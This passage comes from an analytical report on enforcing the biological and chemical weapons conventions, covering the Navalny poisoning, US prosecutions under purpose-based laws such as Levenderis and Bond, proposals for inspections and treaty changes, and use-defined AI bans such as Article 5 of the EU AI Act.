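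None of this has led to a formal finding, but members have shown their opinion in elections to the Executive Council. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat. It received 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

### The toxin in Navalny's samples

Navalny survived the poisoning of August 2020 but died in an Arctic penal colony in February 2024. Russia said he died of natural causes. On 14 February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their analyses of samples from him had "conclusively confirmed" epibatidine, a poison found in South American frogs. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by Germany, France, The Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom* (2026) accused Russia of breaching both the chemical and the biological weapons conventions.

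Their argument has two parts. The first is that the poison could not have been there innocently. It does not occur naturally in Russia, and the Czech Republic (2026) told the Executive Council that there was no "plausible benign explanation" for its presence. According to the Director-General, laboratories have synthesised epibatidine since the 1990s in the search for new painkillers, but abandoned the research because the gap between a useful dose and a dangerous one was too small. He described it as more toxic than VX. Inspectors had reasoned the same way about Iraq's growth medium, but peaceful demand for epibatidine was close to zero, so even a trace was enough to support the argument.

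The second part is that Navalny was in a Russian prison, so only the Russian state had the "means, motive and opportunity". This is strong circumstantial evidence if the samples were genuine. According to Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026), somebody smuggled them out of Russia. The joint statement does not describe how they travelled or who handled them, so outsiders have to trust the five governments on that. The governments made their own national judgments about Russia's compliance, and the OPCW has not made a finding.

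Russian officials called the announcement "necro-propaganda". The state news agency TASS published a complaint that the West was inventing "exotic versions of poisoning, whether with Novichok or tree frog poison".

The OPCW's Director-General quickly addressed the legal question, telling the five governments on 2 March that using any toxic chemical to kill is a breach, whether it comes from a frog or a laboratory. Three days later the governments asked Russia for clarification under Article IX, which gives a state ten days to reply. Russia's reply reached the other Council members on 13 March in the OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026). France was still pursuing the matter in a diplomatic note of 4 May (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026).

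Germany (2026) went further and concluded that Russia had a second undeclared chemical weapons programme besides Novichok. One death does not establish that, because a lethal dose of such a toxic substance is tiny and a single chemist could make it. The Syrian bombs were much better evidence of a programme, because an air force needs factories, filling equipment and stores to use them.

On 3 July the European Union sanctioned six Russian military scientists and researchers, some of whom had worked at a centre called Signal and published articles on the synthesis of epibatidine, according to Adnkronos' *Russia, EU sanctions six individuals involved in Navalny poisoning* (2026). Publishing a synthesis is lawful, and chemists elsewhere did the same while looking for painkillers. But military researchers had less obvious reason to work on a drug that the pharmaceutical industry had given up.

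### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for suspicions like these. Any party can request a challenge inspection of any site on another party's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. But in almost thirty years, no party has requested a challenge inspection.

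One explanation is that the inspectors would probably find nothing. Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW's laboratory, told Meduza, in *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, that an ordinary chemical laboratory had probably made the epibatidine and that its staff could easily remove the traces before inspectors came. The inspected state can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country before letting it into the site, which is more than enough time to clean a laboratory bench, though it might not be enough to hide a factory. The state can then negotiate over what to show.

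The accuser also has to name a place. The five governments had evidence from Navalny's body, which could identify the poison but not the building where it was made. If they know the building, naming it might reveal how they found out.

An inspection that found nothing would also harm the accuser, because the accused government could present the clean report as proof of innocence or request an inspection of its own. These risks are smaller when the accuser already has good evidence of a large plant, and greatest when the suspected stock is small and has left few traces. In the latter cases, governments have had other ways to respond that do not depend on an inspector's findings, such as sanctions and national accusations.

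## National courts: the purpose test in criminal law

American courts decide criminal cases against private individuals using almost the same words as Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention. Article IV obliges each party to prohibit and prevent, on its own territory, what Article I forbids. The United States did so fifteen years after the treaty took effect, through the U.S. Congress' *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* (1990).

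The Act added section 175 to the federal criminal code. Anyone who knowingly made, stockpiled or possessed a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon" could go to prison for life. Possession for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes was not covered, so a prosecutor had to prove that the defendant intended the material for use as a weapon.

Congress also borrowed the treaty's test of types and quantities, but only for confiscating property. The government could get a warrant to seize any agent "of a type or in a quantity" that had no apparent peaceful justification under the circumstances, and in an emergency it could seize the agent without one. At a later hearing, it had to show that its case was more likely true than not. The owner could win by showing that the material had a peaceful purpose and that the type and amount were reasonable for it. The convention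 leaves open who has to prove that a stock is justified, and the Act divided that burden between the government and the owner. The Act also used "or" where the treaty has "and", making clear that an excessive quantity alone was enough.

### Plague in a glove compartment

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man who had belonged to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail from a Maryland repository that supplies laboratories. The staff grew suspicious when he pestered them about the order. The authorities found the vials in the glove compartment of his car, and rifles and blasting caps at his house. Harris said he was researching a book about germ warfare, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*.

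Prosecutors were shaken to learn that no federal law restricted the possession of plague. They could not use section 175 because they could not show that Harris wanted it as a weapon. Burnham, the head of the FBI's domestic terrorism section, told Congress in *Threat of Bioterrorism in America* (1999) that Harris "had broken no law in possessing the agent". But Harris had falsely told the supplier that the bacteria were for his employer. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud, received 18 months' probation and was ordered to stop saying that he worked for the CIA. By then, tests had shown that the bacteria had lost much of their potency.

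Congress responded in 1996 with a list of organisms, and laboratories that sent or received them had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The rule covered only transfers, so someone who already had anthrax, or who grew it from a natural source, did not have to register.

Burnham described three other cases to show how much depended on finding a plan. All involved ricin, a poison extracted from castor beans.

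- Thomas Leahy had a makeshift laboratory in his basement, and prosecutors charged him under section 175. They found it hard to prove that he meant to use his ricin as a weapon. He pleaded guilty only after they added a charge over nicotine sulphate, which he had mixed with a solvent and put in a spray bottle.
- Thomas Lavy carried ricin to the Canadian border along with guns and $98,000 in cash. Burnham said that possessing it was not in itself a federal crime. Lavy killed himself in custody before any trial.
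- Four members of an anti-government group, the Patriots Council, planned to smear ricin on a US marshal's door handles. The FBI discovered the plan and courts convicted all four.

At the same hearing, the Justice Department asked for a new offence of possessing an agent without a peaceful justification. Its witness argued that once somebody has made a weapon, it may be too late to stop an attack. The hearing record, *The Threat of Bioterrorism in America* (House Committee on Commerce, 1999), also contains the main objection, from Representative Bart Stupak. He pointed out that infectious diseases killed more than 100,000 Americans a year, and feared that laboratories would drop vital research if the controls became too burdensome. Congress created the offence only in October 2001, during the anthrax letter attacks, which killed five people.

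### The offence of unjustified possession

Subsection (b) of the current U.S. Code provision, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2022), makes it a crime to knowingly possess a biological agent or toxin if its type or quantity, "under the circumstances, is not reasonably justified" by disease prevention, protection, genuine research or some other peaceful purpose. The maximum sentence is ten years. The prosecutor has to prove that the defendant knew what he had, but not that he had a plan, made a threat or had any hostile intent. The offence excludes agents and toxins still in their natural setting, so growing a castor plant, which contains ricin, is not a crime.

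The words "under the circumstances", which are not in Article I, would have mattered in Harris's case. Three vials of plague are ordinary in a laboratory that studies plague, but a jury could have considered that Harris kept his in a car and had lied to get them. His lawyer could have replied that weakened bacteria were of a type suited to an author's research.

The 2001 law also widened the older and more serious offence in subsection (a). The 1990 definition of "for use as a weapon" excluded possession for peaceful purposes, while the new one covers possession for any purpose that is not peaceful. The burden of proof stayed with the prosecution. At a U.S. Senate hearing some weeks later, a senator complained that prosecutors still had to show why an individual should not have deadly pathogens.

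### Ricin in the freezer

Jeff Levenderis of Akron, Ohio, made ricin in his kitchen around 2000 with a recipe from the internet and kept it in a coffee can in his freezer for a decade. In January 2011, when he was living in a nursing home, a friend asked the fire department how to get rid of it. The FBI called the friend within thirty minutes. Levenderis told the agents who visited him that the powder was ant poison. Three days later he went to their office with a lawyer and admitted that it was ricin.

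Levenderis had considered several uses for the ricin, according to *United States v. Levenderis* (2015), a judgment of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio. One plan was to kill himself by burning down his house, with bottles of ricin in the doorways and signs to keep firefighters out. He had also thought of frightening off a cousin and of poisoning his stepfather's soup.

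The can held 35.9 grams. A government expert testified that this could kill at least 257 people if they inhaled it, although he conceded that nobody knew whether the particles were fine enough to reach the deepest part of the lungs. In 2014 a jury convicted Levenderis under both subsections and of making two false statements about ant poison. The judge set aside the conviction for unjustified possession, because the more serious offence included it, and sentenced him to six years.

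Under a purpose test, defendants can offer innocent explanations such as ant poison. The jury could have judged this one by asking whether anyone needs 36 grams of ricin to kill ants, but the defendant's admission made his purpose easy to establish. By the time of the appeal, he no longer disputed that his purpose was not peaceful.

In December 2014 Cheng Le, who described himself as a broker of luxury goods, tried to buy ricin on an anonymous online market from a seller who was really an FBI employee. He wanted one poisoned pill in a bottle of ordinary vitamins, and some loose ricin to test on small animals. He told the seller that "simple and easy death pills" would be bestsellers. Agents sent him a harmless imitation, watched him collect it in latex gloves and searched his Manhattan flat under a warrant. Le testified that he had known nothing about it and that an associate had used his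 computer. The jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to 16 years for the attempt and for using a stolen identity. Because Le never had any ricin, the proof of his purpose came almost entirely from his messages.

Neither man claimed a real peaceful use in court. Prosecutors have treated people with a plausible peaceful use differently. In 2003 they charged Thomas Butler, a leading plague researcher at Texas Tech University, with smuggling plague samples, transporting them illegally and lying to the FBI, as well as with theft and fraud. The jury acquitted him of smuggling, illegal transport and lying but convicted him on 47 of the 69 counts, according to FAS. Steven Kurtz, an art professor, obtained bacteria from a geneticist for an exhibit about biotechnology. He faced four counts of mail and wire fraud, according to Miller's *Prof to be arraigned today*. A judge later dismissed them. Prosecutors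 could have charged both men with unjustified possession, but they used neither subsection of section 175. They may have doubted that a jury would find a scientist's samples or an artist's exhibit unjustified. As with Harris, it was easier to allege a false statement or a missing permit.

### Poison on a door knob

The equivalent statute on chemical weapons, section 229, adopts the Chemical Weapons Convention's very wide definition, so almost any harmful chemical counts as a weapon unless the holder has it for a permitted purpose.

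In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband was the father of her closest friend's child. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer and bought another toxic chemical on Amazon. Over the following months she went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the car door, the mailbox and the door knob, hoping to give her a rash. The friend got a slight burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. On a literal reading of the law they were right, because both chemicals could kill in high enough doses and revenge is not a peaceful purpose.

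In *Bond v. United States*, in June 2014, all nine Supreme Court justices voted to overturn Bond's chemical weapons conviction. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the government's reading of the statute would cover the detergent under the kitchen sink, and would make a parent who thought of poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar guilty of possessing a chemical weapon. American states prosecute most ordinary crime, and the Court would not assume that Congress had meant to take over so much of it without saying so clearly. It therefore gave "chemical weapon" its everyday meaning, which depends on both the chemical and how it was used. The same chemicals might qualify if somebody put them in a city's water supply. The ruling interpreted only the American statute, although Roberts doubted that the treaty had anything to do with Bond's conduct.

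The difficulty comes from dividing all purposes into peaceful and non-peaceful ones. This works fairly well for governments, which seldom keep nerve agents for reasons that are neither peaceful nor hostile in the treaty's sense. But private people commit many wrongs that are neither peaceful nor anything like chemical warfare.

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that Bond should win, but on constitutional grounds. He thought the statute plainly covered what she did and that the majority had made it "broad and unintelligible". If guilt depended on all the circumstances, he argued, nobody could know in advance whether an act was a felony. He had a point, since the ruling replaced a clear but far too wide definition with one that gives people less warning of what is illegal.

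Levenderis and Le both argued on appeal that *Bond* protected them, and both lost. In Levenderis's case, the Sixth Circuit applied the ruling to section 175 and first considered the substance. Ricin is on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention and on the American health department's list of toxins that could severely threaten the public. The judges found the manner of use "the more difficult question", but decided that bottles of ricin in a burning house could have harmed firefighters and neighbours.

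The appeals court in New York held that Le's use of the internet and the mail made his crime more than a local matter. It added that ricin might be a weapon by its type alone, since it serves no purpose except to kill. That goes too far, because the federal rules the court cited allow registered laboratories to hold ricin. Still, both courts used lists to limit the purpose test.

### Warrants, witnesses and a duty to decide

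These courts had powers that no body under the Biological Weapons Convention has. A judge can authorise a search without the suspect's consent, and a court can order witnesses to testify and hand over records, although defendants may refuse to testify against themselves. The defence can also challenge the evidence. After Levenderis's lawyers challenged the three laboratory tests used to identify ricin, the government withdrew one and ran a more reliable test, which confirmed the result.

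A criminal court also has a rule for doubtful cases, which is to acquit the defendant unless the prosecution proves its case beyond reasonable doubt. If the jurors cannot agree, the government must retry the case or drop it, and the accused has no vote on the verdict.

However, courts hear only the cases that prosecutors bring, and a government is unlikely to prosecute people for work it has ordered. In *Strengthening the BWC and Criminalizing Biological Weapons Under International Law*, Meselson (1997) raised this objection to relying on domestic law and proposed that other countries' courts should have jurisdiction.

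### The Harvard Sussex draft convention

Meselson's paper included a draft treaty from the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons that he directed with Julian Perry Robinson of the University of Sussex. The draft made it a crime for any person to order, plan or knowingly take part in developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical or biological weapons. It copied its definition of biological weapons from Article I, including the test of types and quantities. Officials could not plead that they had acted for the state or under orders. The draft was modeled on treaties covering crimes such as hijacking and torture, which require a country that finds a suspect on its territory to extradite him or consider prosecuting him.

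The *Commentary to the Draft Convention*, from about 2008, explains the drafters' choices. They set no minimum amount because a threshold would give a "safe harbor" to anyone who deliberately stayed below it. They also added a defence for people who reasonably believed that their work was lawful, which would protect a junior scientist in a programme that claimed to be defensive. The commentary mentions Frans van Anraat, whom Dutch judges had already convicted without such a treaty. They found him complicit in war crimes for knowingly supplying Iraq with chemicals for the weapons it used against Iran. That charge depended on the weapons being used in a war, but the draft would also have covered people who only made or stored weapons.

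The Netherlands presented the draft to a European Union legal working group in January 2002, and Britain said later that year that it was willing to see the idea taken forward. The commentary mentions no other government that had publicly taken note of the draft, and no group of states has since made it a treaty. In April 2004 the UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 required every country to outlaw the possession of biological and chemical weapons by private groups and individuals, which addressed the most pressing fear after the attacks of 2001. The resolution does not apply to officials, whom the draft would have exposed to trial in foreign courts.

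## Why no formal finding has been made under the Biological Weapons Convention

Neither the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention nor the UN Security Council has ever decided that a state broke the treaty, though American juries have convicted people under a purpose test that Congress borrowed from it. The lack of a finding has six plausible explanations. Article I may be too vague to apply, or perhaps nobody has the power to investigate. The veto and the practice of consensus may prevent any decision. The evidence may be too secret to show, accusers may prefer quiet diplomacy, or states may have committed few breaches.

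The cases help to test these explanations, because an obstacle that was present when somebody reached a finding cannot be enough on its own to prevent one.

| Case | Who investigated | Evidence of purpose | Who could decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA shellfish toxin, 1975 | A US Senate committee | 11 grams connected to no peaceful work | Parties by consensus; Security Council, with a US veto | No complaint; the deadline for destroying stocks had not passed |
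| Soviet programme, 1979–1994 | Western intelligence agencies and visiting specialists; Meselson's team | Defectors' accounts and Yeltsin's admission | Parties by consensus; Security Council, with a Soviet (later Russian) veto | National compliance judgments; no complaint |
| Iraq, 1991–1998 | UNSCOM | Growth medium far beyond hospital needs, then Iraq's admission | Security Council, where no permanent member protected Iraq | Investigators' finding; no ruling on the convention |
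| Cuba's charge against the United States, 1997 | Nobody independent | Not in dispute; the question was whether the act took place | Parties by consensus | No conclusion |
| American biodefence projects, 2001 | Journalists and the government's own lawyers | A replica bomb, a small plant and a planned anthrax strain | Parties by consensus; Security Council, with a US veto | No party asked for a consultation |
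| Russia's charge against the United States and Ukraine, 2022 | Nobody independent | Culture collections, funding, a patent and a drone | Parties by consensus; Security Council, by nine votes and perhaps with a veto | No consensus; two votes for an inquiry |
| Syria, 2013–2021 | OPCW and UN investigators | Sarin bombs, and chlorine dropped on a hospital | OPCW members, by two-thirds of votes cast | Formal finding |
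| Navalny's death, 2024–2026 | Five European governments | A poison with almost no peaceful use, in a prisoner's body | OPCW members, by two-thirds of votes cast | National compliance judgments |
| Levenderis, 2011–2015 | The FBI | 35.9 grams of ricin and his own statements | A jury | Conviction |

### Vagueness and the number of breaches

Vague wording alone does not prevent a finding. Article I sets no amounts, which has left room for honest disagreement, for example over the CIA's replica of a Soviet bomb. But the Chemical Weapons Convention contains much the same test, and its members applied it to Syria. American jurors applied a version of the test to a man who had told the FBI that his ricin was ant poison.

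Those cases were easy to judge, since nobody drops a sarin bomb for a peaceful purpose, but the Biological Weapons Convention has had easy cases too. In 1992 Russia explicitly acknowledged the Soviet violations of 1975 to 1991 in its annual declaration, according to UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019). In 1996 the parties had an Iraqi admission in front of them and left it out of their Final Document. No formal finding followed in either case, although neither required the parties to interpret a difficult phrase.

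The Russian declaration is also evidence against the idea that there was too little to find. UNIDIR estimates that about 25 states had an offensive programme at some time in the past century, and that most of these programmes were small and short-lived. The count starts in 1915, sixty years before the convention took effect, so breaches of the convention have probably been rare. This helps explain why governments have made few complaints, but not why they made none about the Soviet programme, which continued through the convention's first sixteen years. The estimate also covers only the programmes that became known, many of them after they had ended.

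### Investigators and secret evidence

The lack of investigators better explains why no formal finding has been made. In the Iraq, Syria and Levenderis cases, investigators had the authority to collect facts, and a separate body received their findings. In 1997 and 2022, governments had little more than what the two sides chose to show them.

Two proposals would have given the convention a way to investigate complaints, but neither was adopted. Britain's 1969 draft would have sent complaints of use to the UN Secretary-General, who would have investigated them and reported to the Security Council. The United States and the Soviet Union removed this step. At the first review conference in 1980, Sweden proposed a consultative committee to establish the facts before the Council considered the political questions. The parties agreed only that any of them could call a meeting of experts.

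The negotiators expected little from inspections. The British government thought it "beyond the wit of man to devise" a fully effective system. According to Cross (2021), American officials doubted that the Soviet Union would accept inspectors at all, and their negotiator, James Leonard, called the treaty a "gentleman's agreement".

Britain still held a similar view in 2019, when it described compliance as a matter of "transparency, insight and candour" more than of material balances. Germs reproduce, so a count of them soon goes out of date. But in Iraq, UNSCOM counted growth medium, which does not reproduce, and compared the amount with the known upper limit of what Iraq needed for peaceful purposes. This shows that outsiders can judge possession by its purpose if they have enough access and peaceful need has a known limit.

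Access by invitation achieves less, because it can reassure other governments but will seldom expose a breach. The specialists who visited Soviet institutes in the 1990s came away convinced of a breach, but they reported to their own governments. In 2016 Germany invited 20 international experts to its army's microbiology institute in Munich, and they concluded that its activities were within the permitted purposes. Experts can evidently judge purpose when the host is open with them, but a state with a weapons programme would not invite them, or would prepare the site first.

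Even good inspectors may not settle whether a state has complied, and the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2016) warns against expecting yes-or-no answers from verification. In 1995, for example, UNSCOM publicly concluded that there was "a high risk" Iraq had made agents for weapons. Some other body has to decide whether a high risk amounts to a breach.

Secret evidence is an obstacle to a formal finding mainly because the convention has no inspectorate. In 1980 the United States had to protect its sources, and nobody else could check its claim. An inspectorate could have used the same intelligence as a tip and gathered its own evidence, as the specialists who toured Biopreparat in 1991 did with Pasechnik's information.

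Secrecy cannot fully explain the lack of a formal finding, because the evidence on Sverdlovsk had been published in *Science* by 1994. Presenting evidence does not guarantee a finding either. Russia put forward documents that Zanders describes as supposedly recovered from captured Ukrainian laboratories, but it persuaded very few governments.

### Votes, vetoes and quiet diplomacy

Syria is the best test of how the voting rules affect findings, because two bodies considered similar evidence against the same state. After investigators blamed Syria for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed the continuation of their work, and the Security Council made no finding. The OPCW's members, who have no veto, found Syria in breach over attacks from the same spring.

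The evidence from the Biological Weapons Convention is less direct, because no veto has ever stopped a complaint. Russia's draft resolution in 2022 failed because it received only two of the nine votes it needed. The veto has mattered by deterring governments from making complaints. According to UNIDIR, the Sverdlovsk case never went to the Security Council "probably because" the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation. This is an inference, and American officials had other reasons for caution.

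The effects of consensus can be seen in the 1980 review conference. The United States raised Sverdlovsk in its closing remarks, after the parties had agreed on their Final Declaration, so the accusation could not hold up the agreement and the parties never had to take a position on it.

Article 27 of the UN Charter partly limits the veto by requiring a Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully. This rule would normally cover a decision to investigate a complaint under Article VI of the Convention. Members followed it occasionally until 1960 and have almost entirely ignored it since. Russia and the United States both voted on the Russian complaint in 2022. Even if both had abstained, France or Britain could still have tried to veto the draft, because the rule does not constrain an accused state's allies.

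Governments rely on quiet diplomacy partly because of these obstacles, since they have little reason to lodge a complaint they expect to lose. Britain and the United States raised the Soviet programme privately in 1990, and by 2019 Britain had not started another such consultation, according to UNIDIR. But removing the veto does not remove the reluctance to complain. No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the accused state cannot refuse one.

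Accusers have often made their claims publicly, so "quiet" is also a misleading description of them. The United States accused the Soviet Union in 1980 and has published compliance reports for decades, and five European governments accused Russia of poisoning Navalny. But governments avoid a procedure whose result they cannot control.

The two major obstacles are therefore the lack of independent investigators and the ability of an accused state or its allies to block a decision. States are also reluctant to make accusations, though they would probably be less so if they had a better chance of success. Vague wording and secret evidence make a case harder to prove, but investigators and judges elsewhere have overcome both.

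Delay adds to these obstacles. Yeltsin confirmed the accusation over Sverdlovsk almost twelve years after the United States first made it, and the epidemiological proof came two years after that. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed and the United States needed Russia's cooperation, so governments had little reason to use the evidence once it was convincing. In Syria's case, four years passed between the attacks and the vote, and the same government was still in power and still refusing to cooperate.

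### What the comparison cannot settle

The parties have used their formal procedures on only two accusations, both weak, so nobody knows how a consultative meeting or the Security Council would treat a strong one. The treatment of Iraq suggests that a shocking and well-documented breach by a state without powerful allies might produce a finding under the existing rules.

Most findings elsewhere concern use, which is easier to judge than possession. The Syrian investigators had munition remains and victims to examine, whereas a hidden stock of anthrax may leave no evidence outside the building where it is kept. Iraq is the only state in the table that investigators caught through its holdings, and they did so after it had lost a war. A criminal court can judge possession, but its defendants, unlike many states, have no army and no part in deciding the verdict.

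The table also omits any programme that a state has successfully concealed, so it may understate how much the lack of investigators matters.

### Why biology is hard to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception* (*International Organization*, 2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe propose a general explanation for why the convention has no inspectorate. They note that almost every military technology has civilian uses, yet states have agreed to limit many of these technologies. They argue that the prospects for such agreements depend on two features of the technology.

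Vaynman and Volpe call one of these features distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. When the two uses look alike, states need more intrusive monitoring to detect cheating. The other feature is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When a technology is everywhere, an inspector checking one thing may learn secrets about many others. If a technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, states need inspections that they cannot safely accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

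Their account of long-range rockets illustrates the first feature. In 1964 the Soviet Union and the United States discussed a freeze on missiles, but Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known centres. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

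Vaynman and Volpe place biology in the dead zone from 1953, when the revolution in molecular biology began, alongside technologies such as cyber weapons and modern drones. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement they find covering any of these technologies, and they consider it flawed because it lacks verification. Donald Mahley's objections to the inspection protocol in 2001 closely fit their argument, since he expected visits to reveal too much about everyone else without revealing enough about cheats.

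Their theory is about whether states can agree on controls, but the same two problems also affect later efforts to find a breach. The first arose during the visits to Pokrov and Vigo, and the secrecy of the American biodefence projects is an example of the second.

Chemical weapons are a problem for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and biological technology since 1953 the same ratings. In both, military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and the civilian uses are far more numerous. Yet they put chemicals in a more hopeful category, and only the chemical treaty got inspectors. Mahley's argument that chemical weapons depend on a limited number of recognisable plants would explain the difference, but it would also mean that the ratings are too coarse. Timing may also have mattered, because the biological convention dates from a period when the Soviet Union rejected on-site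 inspection, while the chemical one came after it had accepted intrusive inspections of its missiles in 1987.

Iraq's case also suggests that how easily a technology's peaceful and weapons uses can be told apart can depend on quantity. A kilogram of growth medium could be meant for a hospital or a weapons plant, but 39 tonnes was too much to look like a hospital order.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to manage behaviour than to limit what others possess. They accept that governments could then respond only after the damage is done. The OPCW's finding against Syria followed this pattern, since it began with attacks. For biological weapons, this approach would greatly weaken the current ban, leaving roughly the ban on use in the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

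### When to decide what a law means

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), a paper on the economics of law, distinguishes laws by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. They leave much of the content of a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, to whoever judges the conduct afterwards. The vague general-purpose criterion in Article I is a standard, whereas a limit of one tonne of sarin is a rule.

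Kaplow argues that rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards usually cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the judge. It follows that a rule is worth its extra cost when

number of applications > (extra cost of writing the rule) / (extra cost of applying the standard each time)

Suppose a rule costs 90 units more to write than a standard, but each use of the standard costs 3 units more than a use of the rule. The rule is then cheaper overall once people have applied the law more than 30 times.

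The drafters seem to have been right to choose a standard. There have been two formal accusations in half a century, and working out a lawful quantity of every agent for every kind of laboratory would have been an enormous task for so few disputes. But anyone who runs one of the many thousands of relevant laboratories also has to know what is permitted. A rule might be easier for them to apply, and Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law whose meaning they can easily find out. This supports Leonard's wish for firmer rules inside the American government.

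A standard also needs somebody to decide how it applies to particular cases. American judges did this for the law on biological weapons when they decided how *Bond* applied to ricin, and the OPCW's members did it in 2021 when they voted that spraying certain drugs is inconsistent with law enforcement. Under the biological convention, nobody has ruled on any disputed holding or project. The parties' additional understandings have filled some gaps in advance, but none covers a replica bomb or specifies how much anthrax is too much. Article I therefore remains vague partly because there have been no findings, whereas the usual explanation is that there have been no findings because it is vague.

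### The case for the convention as a norm

Some scholars and officials would say that this discussion applies the wrong test, because a ban can succeed without a formal finding of a violation. *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, credits the convention with building "a global consensus against the weaponization of biology". On this view, the treaty works by making the weapons shameful. No government now defends having them, and those that have had programmes since 1975 have hidden them. Secrecy makes it harder for an army to train with a weapon or threaten anyone with it.

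Some evidence supports this. In 2019 UNIDIR reported that no independently verified public information showed any state maintaining an offensive programme. Russia also gave up the Soviet Union's claimed right to retaliate in kind with biological weapons. UNIDIR counts this among the achievements of the talks with Britain and the United States.

The Soviet record is the hardest test for this view. According to UNIDIR, only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have had biological weapons that could cause mass casualties or great economic harm. The United States renounced its weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so the convention did not cause that decision. Nor did it prevent the Soviet Union from expanding its programme while signing. Tucker concludes in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* that without an enforcement mechanism the ban could not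 prevent systematic Soviet violations, and calls an appeal to the Security Council an "ineffective option".

Stigma did affect Soviet behaviour, but mainly by leading the government to hide the programme and lie about Sverdlovsk. The lies had few consequences while no independent body could expose them. Russia promised to end the programme only after defectors and then Yeltsin had made denial difficult. This suggests that stigma restrains a determined government only when exposure is likely, and investigators would make exposure more likely.

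The norm may have had more effect on other states, though this is hard to isolate. Because of the treaty, some governments that could have built biological weapons probably never considered it. Others may have decided, as Melvin Laird did in 1969, that the weapons were not worth having. The lack of verified reports in 2019 is also weak evidence of restraint, because nobody has the power to verify compliance and there was no independently verified public report of the Soviet programme in 1988 either.

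Without formal findings, a false accuser can also use the stigma of violating the norm. Publishing the evidence offers some protection. Think Global Health, an online magazine, argued that the documents published from the 2022 consultation made it harder for Russia to misrepresent the outcome. When the Russian Defence Ministry later gave its own count of supporters, anyone could compare it with the national statements.

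## AI prohibitions defined by use

Several AI bans now take the same form as Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, prohibiting certain uses of the technology rather than the technology itself. The four described below are a law, a draft, a joint statement by two presidents and a set of contract terms.

| Ban | What an accuser must show | Who can see the evidence | Who decides | Result by late 2026 |
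|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 of the EU's AI Act | That somebody engaged in a listed practice, in some cases by its objective or effect | National authorities with powers of inspection | Those authorities, then the courts | In force since February 2025; no fine publicly known |
| Draft rules on autonomous weapons | That a weapon chooses and attacks targets without enough human control | The state that owns the weapon | Nobody yet | No treaty; more talks |
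| US-Chinese nuclear statement | That a machine took the decision to use nuclear weapons | Each government, for its own forces | Nobody | No known accusation |
| Use limits in suppliers' contracts | That a customer used a model for a prohibited purpose | Mainly the customer | The supplier, or a court if one side sues | The US defence department shut out a supplier that would not drop its limits |

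### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Article 5, which bans a short list of practices, has applied since 2 February 2025.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation comes closest to a purpose test. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A similar clause protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Because the ban covers effects as well as objectives, an authority can rely on evidence of what happened to a system's users instead of documents showing what the company intended. Similarly, under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, an excessive quantity of an agent can establish a violation without proof of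 intent.

Effects can also be hard to judge. Suppose a betting company's chatbot raises the share of customers who return within a week from 10 to 14 per cent. Somebody could confirm the change from the company's logs, but would still have to decide whether the chatbot had manipulated those customers or only reminded them of the site.

Most of the other bans are easier to apply because they name a function together with a place or a method. Companies may not build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras, and an inspector could establish a breach by examining the scraping software and the database. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, but this ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons. The same emotion detector could therefore be lawful in a factory that uses it to prevent accidents and unlawful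 in one that uses it to rate staff.

In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add to the EU's AI Act a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Authorities can check compliance largely by testing what a system produces. The same agreement postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which include a duty to keep automatic logs, so some records that investigators would want will be available later than planned.

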